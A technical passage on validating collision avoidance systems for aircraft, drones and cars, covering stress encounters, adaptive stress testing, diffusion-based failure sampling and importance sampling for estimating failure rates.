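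Much of the difficulty therefore comes from dangerous combinations of ordinary motions, which makes the failures harder to dismiss as impossible than those that depend on the textbook's extreme climb rates. The "Seattle" encounter shows how a tester can start with a plausible event and find a serious flaw. Two aircraft, one climbing and one descending, both intend to level off 1,000 ft apart. Each TCAS has no information about this plan and projects that the other aircraft will keep going, so it advises its own aircraft to cross the other's altitude. By varying this encounter in simulation, engineers found versions in which both pilots followed the advice and the aircraft still passed within 100 ft of each other vertically. One cause was a logic error that could result in a pilot being told to maintain the wrong vertical rate. Version 6.04a corrected the error and resolved every Seattle-type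 encounter in the simulation.

Such a test produces many failures across thousands of runs, so engineers have to sort them into categories that a designer can reason about. Both Drumm and Chludzinski compared each result with the planned encounter. They called a failure unresolved if the aircraft would have passed within 100 ft of each other vertically even without TCAS, and induced if they would have passed safely without it. For version 7.1, Chludzinski also grouped the failures by encounter class, initial vertical rates and sequence of advisories, then studied one representative from each group in detail.

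TCAS II version 7.1 changed the rules for reversing an advisory when one pilot ignores it, as happened over Überlingen. It also replaced an instruction to adjust vertical speed with one to level off. The stress encounters show the effect of these changes relative to version 7.

| Encounter | Near mid-air collisions removed | New near mid-air collisions |
|---|---|---|
| One pilot ignores the advisory | 648 | 40 |
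| The intruder has no TCAS | 223 | 18 |
| Both pilots follow the advisories | 0 | 23 |

The failures in the last row were unexpected, and the investigation traced most of them to one pattern. An aircraft climbing or descending at 5,000 ft/min receives an advisory to go the other way. It takes time to change direction, and the tracking software lags behind it, so for several seconds both aircraft appear to be moving the same way vertically. The new rule treats this as a pilot ignoring the advisory and reverses the advisory unnecessarily. In 21 of the 23 cases, both aircraft also reported altitude in steps of 100 ft, an unusual combination with this equipment. Chludzinski judged the failures undesirable but no cause for alarm.

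That judgement needed information from outside the test. The stress encounters aren't weighted by how often they occur, so subtracting the 81 new failures from the 871 removed ones doesn't measure the gain in safety. The same problem came up in 1996, when version 6.04a had more than twice as many failures as an older version in four kinds of encounter. The evaluators set these failures aside because they expected such encounters to be very rare, but Drumm also recommended collecting more data on how often aircraft fly at 3,000 ft/min or more, or level off less than 1,000 ft apart. For version 7.1, the companion study *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2009) used the statistical encounter model instead of stress encounters.

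Engineers also gave less weight to problems that had appeared only in simulation. An early draft of version 7.1 included a fix for unhelpful reversals that nobody had observed in flight. When tests showed the fix made matters worse for pilots who obeyed, the designers withdrew it so it would not delay the changes prompted by real events in Europe.

Reusing these encounters for ACAS X allows a direct comparison with TCAS on cases already known to be difficult, but it may make ACAS X look better than it is. The generator timed the manoeuvres to occur at the worst moment for TCAS, and ACAS X alerts at different times. A turn or level-off that begins just as TCAS commits to an advisory might come a few seconds too early or too late to cause difficulty for ACAS X. A fair test would time the manoeuvres separately for each system.

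A generator of this kind can also vary only a limited number of quantities. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues) points out that earlier parametric tests of TCAS described an encounter with only a few numbers, and that the likelihood of the failures they found is hard to assess. Sampling from an encounter model would give the likelihood, but near mid-air collisions are so rare that finding them this way is very slow. The paper therefore searches for likely failures directly.

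### Sensor errors and pilots

All four sources supply flight paths. Sensor readings and pilot responses come from other models, which have often been much simpler. In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, Stroeve argues that standard validation has understated how much sensor readings and pilot responses vary.

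The usual method simulates each encounter once, with perfect sensors and fixed pilot delays. Analysts then allow for altimeter error by adding a random amount to the final vertical distance between the aircraft. This can miss large changes in the outcome, because the avoidance system acts on the measured altitude, and a small error can change its advice.

In one of Stroeve's examples, two aircraft using ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, are both descending and only one pilot responds. With perfect sensors, that pilot first gets an instruction to keep descending, then one to climb five seconds later, and the aircraft pass 1,376 ft apart vertically. With realistic sensor errors, the pilot sometimes gets an instruction to descend faster instead, causing a near mid-air collision. The combined altimeter error of the two aircraft has a standard deviation of 76 ft. Adding that error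 to the separation calculated with perfect sensors would almost never reduce it from 1,376 ft to below 100 ft, since that would take an error of about 17 standard deviations.

In his 2023 work, Stroeve included the altimeter errors in the simulation and compared the results with those from the usual method. Including the errors raised the estimated probability of a near mid-air collision.

| Flight paths | Increase for TCAS | Increase for ACAS Xa |
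|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns only | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes of vertical rate only | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

The 63% applies to a small number because sensor errors contributed very little to the total risk in encounters with only horizontal turns. The percentages also do not translate into a change in risk for real flights. Each set contains 50,000 random encounters that would all have ended in a near mid-air collision without an avoidance system, with no estimate of how often such encounters occur. The gap between the two systems is more informative. Stroeve suggests that the designers may have tuned ACAS Xa so closely to simulations using the shortcut that it became less robust to real sensor errors. If so, the logic has overfitted its evaluation model, which can happen when designers repeatedly test and adjust a policy in the same simulator. The comparison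 does not test Stroeve's explanation.

The pilots in Stroeve's three pilot models varied in how quickly and strongly they responded, and in two of the models they might not respond at all. This variation typically contributed more to the remaining risk than anything else, including the sensors, and it had a much larger effect than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa. How much larger depends heavily on the pilot model, so a single figure would be misleading.

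A standard test may also miss a failure if it assumes that the worst case is a pilot who ignores the system's advice. In another example, the aircraft pass 659 ft apart when both pilots respond normally, and 450 ft apart when one ignores the advice. But when that pilot responds slowly, the aircraft come within the limits for a near mid-air collision. The slow pilot has just begun to follow the first advisory when the system, having detected no response, reverses its advice to both aircraft.

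Some failures appear only in longer scenarios. Stroeve simulated ACAS Xu, a version for drones that also gives horizontal guidance, from five minutes before the closest approach. When two drones converged at 45° at the same speed and one followed the guidance with a 12-second delay, that drone kept turning away and back and never got past the other. The drones stayed 1.4 km apart, so no safety test would have counted this as a near mid-air collision, but the drone following the guidance could not reach its destination. A 50-second encounter would be too short to show this pattern.

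### Working back from causes

In hazard analysis, the analyst starts with an accident and works out what would have to happen for it to occur. The stunt-driving researchers chose their test parameters this way, and the same method can produce whole scenarios. Suppose two aircraft collide although both have working avoidance systems and both pilots obey them. One possible cause is that the systems misjudged which aircraft was higher and directed each towards the other. This requires a combined altimeter error larger than the real vertical gap. With Stroeve's figure of 76 ft for the combined error, two aircraft in level flight 84 ft apart vertically would appear in the wrong order about one time in seven. The scenario to test is therefore two aircraft in level flight less than 100 ft apart vertically, each with an altimeter that errs towards the other.

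Analysts can derive scenarios from an understanding of how the system works. Each scenario then has a known cause, which makes a failure easier to interpret than one found in a sweep. The method also needs no recordings of the event, which is useful for new kinds of aircraft. The US encounter model came almost entirely from aircraft with pilots on board, and Kochenderfer and colleagues warn against assuming that unmanned aircraft will get into the same situations. An analyst can still ask what happens when the link to a remote pilot adds several seconds of delay.

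In 1996, Drumm proposed a class of encounters in which aircraft overshoot the altitude where they meant to level off. The generator had no such class, although overshooting is an obvious way to lose planned separation.

Hazard analysis is limited by the causes analysts think to list, and it works poorly for failures that involve a long chain of causes. Most of the surprising failures in version 7.1 required a very high vertical rate, coarse altitude reports, a lagging tracker and a new reversal rule at the same time. Engineers could explain this chain clearly after the simulation had produced it, but they probably would not have listed it beforehand.

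### Scenes from learned world models

An encounter model is a small generative model that learns from recordings and produces new examples like them. Learned world models extend this idea to raw sensor data. A neural network trains on large amounts of video and other recordings until it can predict what a camera will show next, given what the vehicle or robot does. A tester can then request a rare scene, such as a flooded street or an animal on a motorway, and run the policy inside it. Unlike a replayed recording, the scene responds to the policy's actions.

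The older encounter model shows why such a request is hard to meet. Suppose a tester wants one of the aircraft to be flying by visual rules. Changing only that entry would produce visual flights at altitudes where such aircraft seldom go. The simplest correct method that Kochenderfer and colleagues describe is to generate complete encounters and discard those that do not match the request. This preserves the relationships in the data, but if only one encounter in 100,000 matches, each success takes 100,000 attempts on average. In return, the tester knows how likely the requested encounter was. A world model that turns a written description into video generally provides no such figure, so its scenes have the same drawback as the old stress encounters.

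The tester also has to check whether the generated scenes are realistic. One way is to measure something the developers did not train the model to reproduce, as the aviation researchers did with altitude crossings. For a driving model, this might be how hard other cars brake. Another way is to run the same policy in real drives and in generated copies of them, and see whether it fails in the same places. Both methods need real recordings, but the most useful scenes are ones nobody has recorded, and good results on ordinary traffic are weak evidence that a generated flood is realistic. For unrecorded scenes, the tester can at least check the physics, such as whether the camera and the laser scanner give the same distances, or whether a car on ice takes as long to stop as it should. These checks don't establish whether a frightened driver would react the way the scene shows.

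## Searching for the most likely failure

The methods described so far all start with a tester choosing which parameter to sweep or which class of encounter to generate. A few chosen numbers can describe a failure with one dramatic cause, but many failures build up over many steps. For example, an aircraft might drift down slightly, turn a little towards another aircraft, and begin to climb just as the system commits to its advice. No single step is unusual, so a tester would not think to list the sequence.

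Testers cannot try every sequence of steps. If a pilot had only three options each second, a 50-second encounter would allow about 7 × 10²³ sequences. Testers can speed up random sampling by biasing it towards the failures they expect, but Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that this may prevent them from finding unexpected ones.

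Adaptive stress testing uses a search to build the scenario step by step. Lee and colleagues proposed it in 2015 and tried it on a prototype of ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) covers the same experiments at greater length and extends the method.

### Turning the decision problem around

In adaptive stress testing, the policy stays fixed and a second decision-maker, the adversary, chooses the disturbances that would otherwise be random. The adversary has to reach a failure by the most probable route. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t, and p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability density that the tester's model gives it in state sₜ, the problem is to

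maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T₋₁ | s_T₋₁), subject to the run ending in a failure.

Finding a failure would often be too easy if the search ignored probabilities. As Lee and colleagues point out, an oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, and no policy could avoid the crash.

Reinforcement learning can solve this problem once the objective becomes a sum of rewards. The adversary receives:

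- log p(x | s) at each step before the end, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities;
- a fixed bonus, R_E, if the run ends in a failure;
- a penalty of −d if the run ends safely, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failure.

The 2015 paper began with a penalty of minus infinity for every safe run. This matches the original problem exactly, but it gives a miss of 200 ft the same score as a miss of five miles, so the search has no guidance until it finds a failure by chance. Basing the penalty on miss distance provides that guidance. Once a run fails, a worse failure doesn't improve the score, so the search optimizes only the probability of the path.

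This reward can favour a failure caused by several moderate disturbances over one caused by a single extreme disturbance. Suppose the disturbances are independent standard Gaussians, one per step, and compare two failing paths with the same number of steps. The log-density of each path is a constant minus half the sum of the squared disturbances. Half that sum is 5²/2 = 12.5 for a path with one 5-sigma disturbance and 4 × 1.5²/2 = 4.5 for a path with four 1.5-sigma disturbances, with zeros elsewhere in both. The difference is 8, so the second path has e⁸, or about 3,000, times the density of the first.

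The second path's disturbances add up to more, 6 against 5, but squaring penalizes large disturbances heavily. If a failure requires a total push of 6, the penalty is 18 when the push comes in one step, 4.5 when it is spread evenly over four steps, and 2 when it is spread over nine. The search therefore tends towards the slow build-ups that hand-chosen scenarios miss.

The bonus also has to be large enough. If we leave out the constant, a run with no disturbances scores −d if it ends safely, while the 5-sigma failure scores R_E − 12.5. The failure scores higher only if R_E + d is greater than 12.5. With a small bonus and a miss distance measured in miles, the search could return a safe flight with no disturbances as its best result.

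Comparing the densities of paths of different lengths is unreliable. Each extra step with zero disturbance multiplies the density by about 0.4, so a failure ten steps later has roughly a ten-thousandth of the density for that reason alone. Changing the units can reverse this effect. If the disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the new units, each step with zero disturbance multiplies the density by about 4, and later failures look more likely.

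The definition of miss distance also matters. Lee and colleagues used the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point. By this measure, an aircraft that passes 150 ft directly above another is closer to failure than one that passes 450 ft to the side at the same altitude, but only the second is a near mid-air collision.

### Tree search and deep learning

The ACAS X prototype was a compiled program whose internal state the testers could not read or reset. Lee and colleagues therefore had the adversary choose random seeds, which are numbers that start a random number generator. The same seed always produces the same disturbance, so the search can return to an earlier moment in an encounter by restarting the simulator and replaying the seeds that led there. After each step, the simulator only has to output the step's probability, the miss distance and whether a failure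 has occurred.

They chose the seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from computer Go. Each branch of the tree is a sequence of seeds. An iteration starts at the beginning of the encounter and works down the tree. At each point, it either tries a new seed or reuses the one with the highest value of

Q + c √(log N / n),

where Q is the average total reward that has followed that seed, N is the number of visits to the point, n is the number of times the search has tried the seed there, and c sets how much to explore. A seed with few trials gets a large bonus. When the run leaves the known tree, the search adds one new point, finishes the run with random seeds and updates the averages along the path. It also keeps a record of the best complete run so far.

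A separate rule limits how many seeds the search may try at each point. With Lee and colleagues' settings, the limit is about 0.5 N^0.85, where N is the number of times the search has visited that point, so after 2,000 iterations it has tried about 320 versions of the first second. Without a limit, every run would start with a new first second, and the results would never show which ones were worth pursuing.

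Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so a search over seeds cannot make a gust slightly stronger. It can only draw another from the disturbance model. A disturbance above 1.5 sigma turns up about once in 15 draws, but one above 5 sigma turns up about once in 3.5 million, and 2,000 runs of 50 steps contain only 100,000 draws. If only a single violent disturbance can make the policy fail, a search of this size will probably miss that failure.

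With deep reinforcement learning, a neural network takes the simulator's state as input and outputs a disturbance, so training can adjust the disturbance gradually. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren and colleagues (2019) compared this method with tree search on a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing. The network found failures that were more likely than those tree search found, and it needed fewer calls to the simulator.

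A trained network can also work from many starting states, whereas a search tree applies only to the state where it began. But the network needs access to enough of the simulator's state to choose well. Lipkis and Agogino train such an adversary with a small reward at each step for getting closer to failure, instead of a single penalty at the end. These rewards add up to the total reduction in distance to failure over the run, so the adversary gains nothing by moving away from failure and back.

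### Near mid-air collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues searched encounters with two and three aircraft, all carrying the ACAS X prototype. The two-aircraft encounters started from states drawn from the US encounter model. For three aircraft, they used a "star" arrangement, in which the aircraft start evenly spaced around a circle and head for the centre, meeting after about 40 seconds.

The adversary controlled only how the pilots would fly without advice, and the encounter model supplied the probability of each change in speed, turn rate or vertical rate. Everything else was fixed. The sensors had no noise, and pilots obeyed every advisory after the standard five- and three-second delays. While a pilot was following an advisory, the adversary could still change the aircraft's speed and turn rate.

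| Aircraft | Starting states searched | Iterations per search | Searches that found a near mid-air collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| Three | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |

The 18% is not a collision rate, because the adversary chose the pilots' movements, and the starting states already favoured close encounters. To evaluate the search itself, Lee and colleagues compared tree search with random sampling on 100 two-aircraft encounters, giving both the same computing time on a laptop. Tree search found more near mid-air collisions as the time increased, while random sampling found none, even with about 40 minutes. Tree search was clearly better here, but we can't calculate how many times better because random sampling found none. The experiment did not include any other guided search method.

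The researchers sorted the two-aircraft failures into groups by hand and found that few had a single cause. In one failure, an aircraft changed its vertical rate twice before receiving any advice, while the two aircraft turned towards each other. ACAS X then advised the first aircraft to climb. During the pilot's five-second delay, the aircraft crossed in altitude, so the climb began from below the other aircraft. The system reversed its advice, but the second delay left too little time to prevent a near mid-air collision 36 seconds into the encounter. A scenario with only a few parameters would probably miss a failure that builds up this slowly.

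Other failures involved a turn at about 1.5 times the standard rate, or a pilot who accelerated hard in the wrong direction before obeying the advisory. In some failures, a level aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft just as the two were about to pass. Real systems warn pilots about nearby traffic before issuing an advisory, but the simulator did not model these warnings. Lee and colleagues therefore considered the sudden manoeuvres even rarer than their model implied.

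The most instructive three-aircraft failure was a deadlock. The avoidance systems coordinate in pairs, deciding which aircraft in each pair goes up and which goes down. An aircraft that receives opposite demands from its two neighbours normally stays level while they pass above and below it. In the deadlock, all three aircraft received conflicting demands and then the same vertical rate to follow, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. This failure comes from the way the systems coordinate and can happen without extreme flying.

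Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the ACAS X developers, to inform the design and help them assess the remaining risk. The results also contributed to the safety case for certification, and the US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in 2018. But the developers already knew about the deadlock, and the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on it. Its rediscovery is good evidence that the search can find real design flaws, but weaker evidence that it finds new ones. Neither paper identifies a change to the logic that began with a search result. The researchers noted that intervening earlier would reduce the risk from the sudden manoeuvres but increase the alert rate, and they left that choice to the designers.

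### The version for small drones

NASA researchers later applied the method to ACAS sXu, a version for small drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues trained the adversary with proximal policy optimisation, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm that performed significantly better than tree search. Because the drones are small, they defined failure more narrowly, as two aircraft coming within 50 ft horizontally and 15 ft vertically.

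In a 2023 presentation, Lipkis and Agogino reported that their adversary produced such a failure 97% of the time. The adversary controlled the pilots' turn rates, vertical rates and forward acceleration. The simulated drones could accelerate at up to half the acceleration due to gravity (g). Pilots began to comply with advice after one second, but they accelerated vertically at only a quarter to a third of g. They turned at 3° per second, so a 90° turn took 30 seconds.

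These conditions left the avoidance system limited room to recover, so the 97% mainly measures how effective the adversary was. It is not an estimate of how often drones would come that close in service. A high rate is still useful to a developer because it provides plenty of failures to study without thousands of wasted runs. The project's stated goal was to give the ACAS sXu developers tools and infrastructure for stress testing during their own work. Lipkis and Agogino's software, AdaStress, is hosted on JuliaHub under a NASA open-source licence.

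### Where the search breaks

A search for the most likely failure tends to find the same failure repeatedly. Lipkis and Agogino explain that with enough training, all the best results become minor variations of one optimum. Changing the solver does not fix this, because the reward does not favor finding a different kind of failure. Testers can run many searches from different starting states, as Lee and colleagues did, but each tree search starts from scratch and may only rediscover a failure that another search has already found.

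The ranking of failures is also easy to misread, because the density of one exact path is not the probability of that kind of failure. In the Gaussian example, the chance that the disturbance exceeds 5 sigma at one given step is about 2.9 in 10 million. The chance that it exceeds 1.5 sigma at all four given steps is about 2 in 100,000. The four-step event is therefore about 70 times as likely, although its path had 3,000 times the density. If the 5-sigma shock could cause a failure at any of 50 steps, the four-step event would be only about 1.4 times as likely. Lee and colleagues' two-aircraft failure at 36 seconds had a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Lipkis and Agogino warn that readers can mistake such numbers for extremely low risks.

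Even the ranking depends on the disturbance model. If the disturbances follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian with the same standard deviation, the negative log density is, up to a constant, √2 times the sum of the absolute disturbances in standard deviations. This is 7.1 for the single 5-sigma shock and 8.5 for the four smaller disturbances, so the single shock now has about four times the density. Choosing between the two distributions requires good data on extreme disturbances, which is where the radar-based encounter model is weakest.

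A search cannot find a failure that depends on something the model leaves out. The ACAS X searches used perfect sensors and fixed pilot delays, so they could not have found the failures that Stroeve later attributed to altimeter errors or slow pilots.

A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft searches, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near mid-air collision was impossible from that starting state or the search had missed it. With random sampling, 2,000 independent runs without a failure would put the failure probability below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. A guided search gives no such bound because its runs are not independent draws from the model.

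This weakens the textbook's advice that designers can feel more confident when the most likely failure a search finds is extremely implausible. The advice holds only if the search would have found a more plausible failure if one existed. Testers can check this by planting a known fault in the policy and seeing whether the search finds it. The deadlock was an accidental test of this kind, and the search found it.

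### Starting somewhere cheaper

Some searches find nothing because each run takes too long. One remedy is to search in a simplified simulator first, then carry the failures over to the detailed one. Lipkis and Agogino mention a method that refines these failures by retraining the adversary backwards along the failing path. The adversary starts a few steps from the end, and training gradually moves the start earlier until the whole path leads to failure in the detailed simulator. This makes rare failures much easier to reach, but it can only improve on failures that the simplified simulator has already produced. Searching a weaker version of the policy first has a similar advantage and limit.

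*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses tests that need few resources to choose which resource-intensive tests to run. It learns from a few resource-intensive tests how the other tests' warnings of failure go wrong, then corrects those warnings when choosing the next test. It also favours scenarios that are realistic and unlike those already tested. In driving, robot manipulation and four-legged walking, the method at best found twice as many failures as random sampling and standard adaptive methods, and the extra failures included severe and varied ones that the other methods missed.

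A tester can also replace most simulations with a surrogate, a model trained to predict whether a test will fail. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) describes a surrogate that corrects itself as real test results arrive, but notes that a poor initial surrogate may slow this correction in complex systems. A tester with no good guess about where failures lie can spread the tests evenly, as a space-filling design does. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends this if the hardest tasks expose no failures. In a 50-step encounter, however, there are so many possible sequences that evenly spread tests would lie far apart.

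### Sampling many different failures

A more direct way to avoid finding the same failure repeatedly is to draw a varied sample of failures, with likely ones appearing more often, instead of searching for the single most likely one. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) does this with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, which turns random noise into a realistic sample in small steps. The method draws disturbances from the tester's model, simulates them and ranks the runs by how close they came to failure. It then trains the network on the closest runs, uses it to generate disturbances meant to come even closer, and repeats the process.

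To measure variety, the researchers collected 1,000 failures of each test system by random sampling and defined coverage as the fraction of these failures with at least one generated failure nearby. They compared their method with adaptive stress testing, giving both the same number of simulations. The table shows two of the problems, a lunar lander that must touch down on its pad and an F-16 autopilot that must avoid hitting the ground.

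| System | Method | Generated runs that failed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | Diffusion model | 67% | 0.876 |
| Lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.031 |
| F-16 | Diffusion model | 69% | 0.981 |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.002 |

The difference is clearest for the lander, where adaptive stress testing was better at causing failures, but nearly all of them came from one small part of the range. The lander's failures fell into two groups, each produced by a steady error in its measured position and orientation that made it drift off the pad. For the F-16, the researchers found no separate groups, so a coverage of 0.002 means that adaptive stress testing returned near-copies of one failure, not that it missed other kinds. The 41% for adaptive stress testing is an average over five training runs with a very large spread, so two runs may have worked almost every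 time and the other three almost never. The coverage comparison also favours the diffusion model, because adaptive stress testing looks for a single most likely path and doesn't try to cover the range.

In those tests, each system always began in the same state. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to any starting state and tested it on a simulated car crossing a junction. The disturbances were errors in the car's measurements of another vehicle's position and speed. The paper compared the extended method with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a bell-shaped distribution to the runs that came closest to a collision.

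| Other vehicle comes from | Collisions per million random runs | Diffusion: runs that collided | Cross-entropy: runs that collided | Diffusion: coverage | Cross-entropy: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.5 | 21.3% | 0% | 0.80 | none |
| North | 757 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| West | 22 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 92 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.78 | 0.38 |

The gain over random sampling varies widely. The diffusion model produced collisions about 150,000 times as often as random sampling for vehicles from the south, but only about six times as often for those from the north. For the northern vehicles, the cross-entropy method produced more collisions than the diffusion model but covered much less of the range, and Wang and colleagues note that this trade-off sometimes occurs. Concentrating on a few disturbances that reliably cause failure wastes fewer runs but finds less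 variety than exploring less certain ones.

For vehicles from the west, more than half of the known collisions had no generated collision nearby, so a sampler built for variety can still miss many collisions. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each direction. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) explains that an imbalance between the directions had caused the model to overlook collisions with vehicles from some of them. The tester therefore had to know in advance how to divide up the problem, which is part of what the search was meant to find out.

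Measuring coverage also takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues needed three weeks on a computer cluster to collect enough random collisions, with 707 million runs for vehicles from the south alone. For a system as safe as an airliner's, collecting enough random failures might be impossible, and a tester would have to trust coverage results from less safe systems.

*DreamTest* (2026) counts how many distinct failure behaviours a search finds within a fixed number of simulator runs. This measure does not need a complete set of known failures, and small variations of one failure do not inflate it. The count depends on how the tester decides whether two failures are distinct. For example, a lander that drifts off the left side of its pad and one that drifts off the right could count as two failures, or as one if the same sensor fault explains both.

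## Estimating how often a failure would happen

The percentage of failures in a stress test or failure search doesn't measure how often a system would fail in service, because the tester chose the scenarios. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports two simulated tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. In one test, 79% of the cases with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk ended in a collision. In the other, which was designed to estimate a crash rate, the vehicle crashed about three times per thousand miles.

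The 79% depends on how the team picked its 33 cases. According to the companion methods paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they graded possible cases by risk, left out the trivial and the unavoidable ones, and sampled the riskiest most heavily. They were testing whether the car could handle each situation, and deliberately did not calculate a crash rate.

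A failure rate in service is a sum over categories of scenario:

P(failure) = Σ P(category) × P(failure | category).

A stress test estimates how often a policy fails in a difficult kind of encounter, but not how often that kind of encounter occurs. A policy that fails in 40% of these encounters will have 4 such failures per 10,000 encounters overall if they make up one encounter in 1,000, but only 4 per 10 million if they make up one in a million.

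### Counting failures in ordinary runs

The direct way to estimate a failure rate is to draw scenarios from P, the tester's best account of how likely each scenario is in real use, and calculate the fraction that fail. The three collisions in 10,000 runs of the textbook's optimised policy give an estimate of 0.0003. *Policy Validation* measures the uncertainty with the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, where n is the number of runs. The standard error here is 0.0173/100, or 0.000173. The relative error, which is the standard error divided by the estimate, is about 0.58.

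The usual 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from about −0.4 to 6.4 collisions per 10,000 runs. It includes zero and negative rates, but there were three collisions, so the rate must be above zero. The formula assumes bell-shaped errors, which is a poor approximation with so few failures. An exact binomial calculation gives about 0.6 to 8.8 collisions per 10,000 runs, so the top of the range is 14 times the bottom.

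For rare failures, the relative error is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of failures observed. Ten collisions in a million runs give a relative error of about 32%, which is not much better than the first result despite a hundred times as many runs. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 failures, which means 330,000 runs for the textbook policy and ten billion for a policy that fails once in 100 million runs.

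With no failures at all, the standard error is zero and tells the tester nothing, but a clean record still sets an upper limit. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Ten thousand runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%. Human drivers in Michigan crash about three times per million miles, according to the figure Liu and colleagues use. If each mile counts as an independent run, a self-driving car would need to drive a million miles without a crash to show that it is no worse. For an outcome that happens once in 100 million miles, it would need to drive 300 million miles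 without one.

The upper limit on the failure rate applies only to the policy that was run, so a developer who changes the policy after a failure has to start counting runs again. The limit also applies only to the distribution of scenarios the runs came from. If a policy completes ten thousand stress scenarios without a failure, the result limits its failure rate for that mix of scenarios, which may be very different from the mix in service.

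### Reweighting a biased sample

Importance sampling lets a tester run mostly difficult scenarios and still estimate the rate under P. The tester draws trajectories from a different distribution, P′, called the proposal. The quantity to estimate is Σ f(τ)P(τ), where f(τ) is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing each term by P′(τ) gives

Σ f(τ)P(τ) = Σ f(τ) × [P(τ)/P′(τ)] × P′(τ).

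The right-hand side is an average over trajectories drawn from P′, with each result multiplied by the weight P(τ)/P′(τ). If the tester makes a scenario 500 times as common as it really is, each failure in it counts as 1/500 of a failure.

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is difficult, and the tester makes half of 10,000 runs difficult. Each difficult run gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each ordinary run gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If 2,000 of the difficult runs and none of the ordinary ones end in a collision, the raw failure share is 20%. The weighted estimate is 2,000 × 0.002/10,000 = 0.0004, which is the 40% collision rate among difficult runs multiplied by the 1 in 1,000 chance of a difficult encounter. Its relative error is about 2%, and direct sampling would need about six million runs to match that.

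That 2% is too optimistic. The 5,000 collision-free ordinary runs only show that the collision rate in ordinary encounters is below about 3 in 5,000, or 0.0006, and that limit is larger than the whole estimate. If ordinary encounters do carry a small risk, the estimate leaves it out and the standard error does not reflect it.

The weight of a whole run is the product of the weights at each step. The policy's choices have the same probability under P and P′, so these probabilities cancel, and the tester can compute the weight without knowing how the policy works.

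### Choosing the proposal

The best possible proposal is

P*(τ) = |f(τ)| P(τ) / Σ |f(τ′)| P(τ′),

where the sum runs over all trajectories. When f marks collisions, P* produces nothing but collisions, in the proportions in which they would really occur. Every one of them has the same weight, which equals the collision probability, so a single run would give the exact answer. The catch is that the denominator is the collision probability, so building P* requires the number the tester is trying to find.

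Testers therefore use approximations. In one textbook example, the two aircraft start 20 seconds apart instead of 40, to make collisions more common. The textbook calculates the collision probability for each starting altitude and vertical rate on a coarse grid, then draws starting states in proportion to those probabilities. This importance sampling produced 939 collisions, compared with 246 from direct sampling with the same number of runs. Its estimate was close to the final value within 10,000 runs, and the two methods agreed by 50,000.

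The gain is modest. Even if all 939 collisions had equal weight, the estimate would be only as precise as one from about 3.8 times as many direct runs. The example biases only the starting state, and the chapter notes that biasing the random accelerations too would produce more collisions. The proposal also picks the most dangerous starts too often. For cases where the same start may or may not end in a collision, Corso and colleagues report a formula that uses the square root of the collision probability. A start with a 1% chance of collision would then come up a tenth as often as one with a 100% chance, instead of a hundredth as often.

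(The chapter's text gives starting altitudes of −10 to 10 m and vertical rates of −200 to 200 m/s. These are the wrong way round, since its plot of the proposal shows altitudes from −200 to 200 m and rates from −10 to 10 m/s. A vertical rate of 200 m/s is about 39,000 ft/min.)

A proposal must give some probability to every scenario that could really happen and end in failure. If it leaves one out, that scenario never comes up in testing, weighting can't correct for it, and the estimate will tend to be too low however many runs the tester adds. This can happen with the textbook's grid. If the coarse model gives a zero chance of collision from a starting state where the real system can collide, the proposal never samples that state. Drawing some of the runs from P guards against this with little extra effort.

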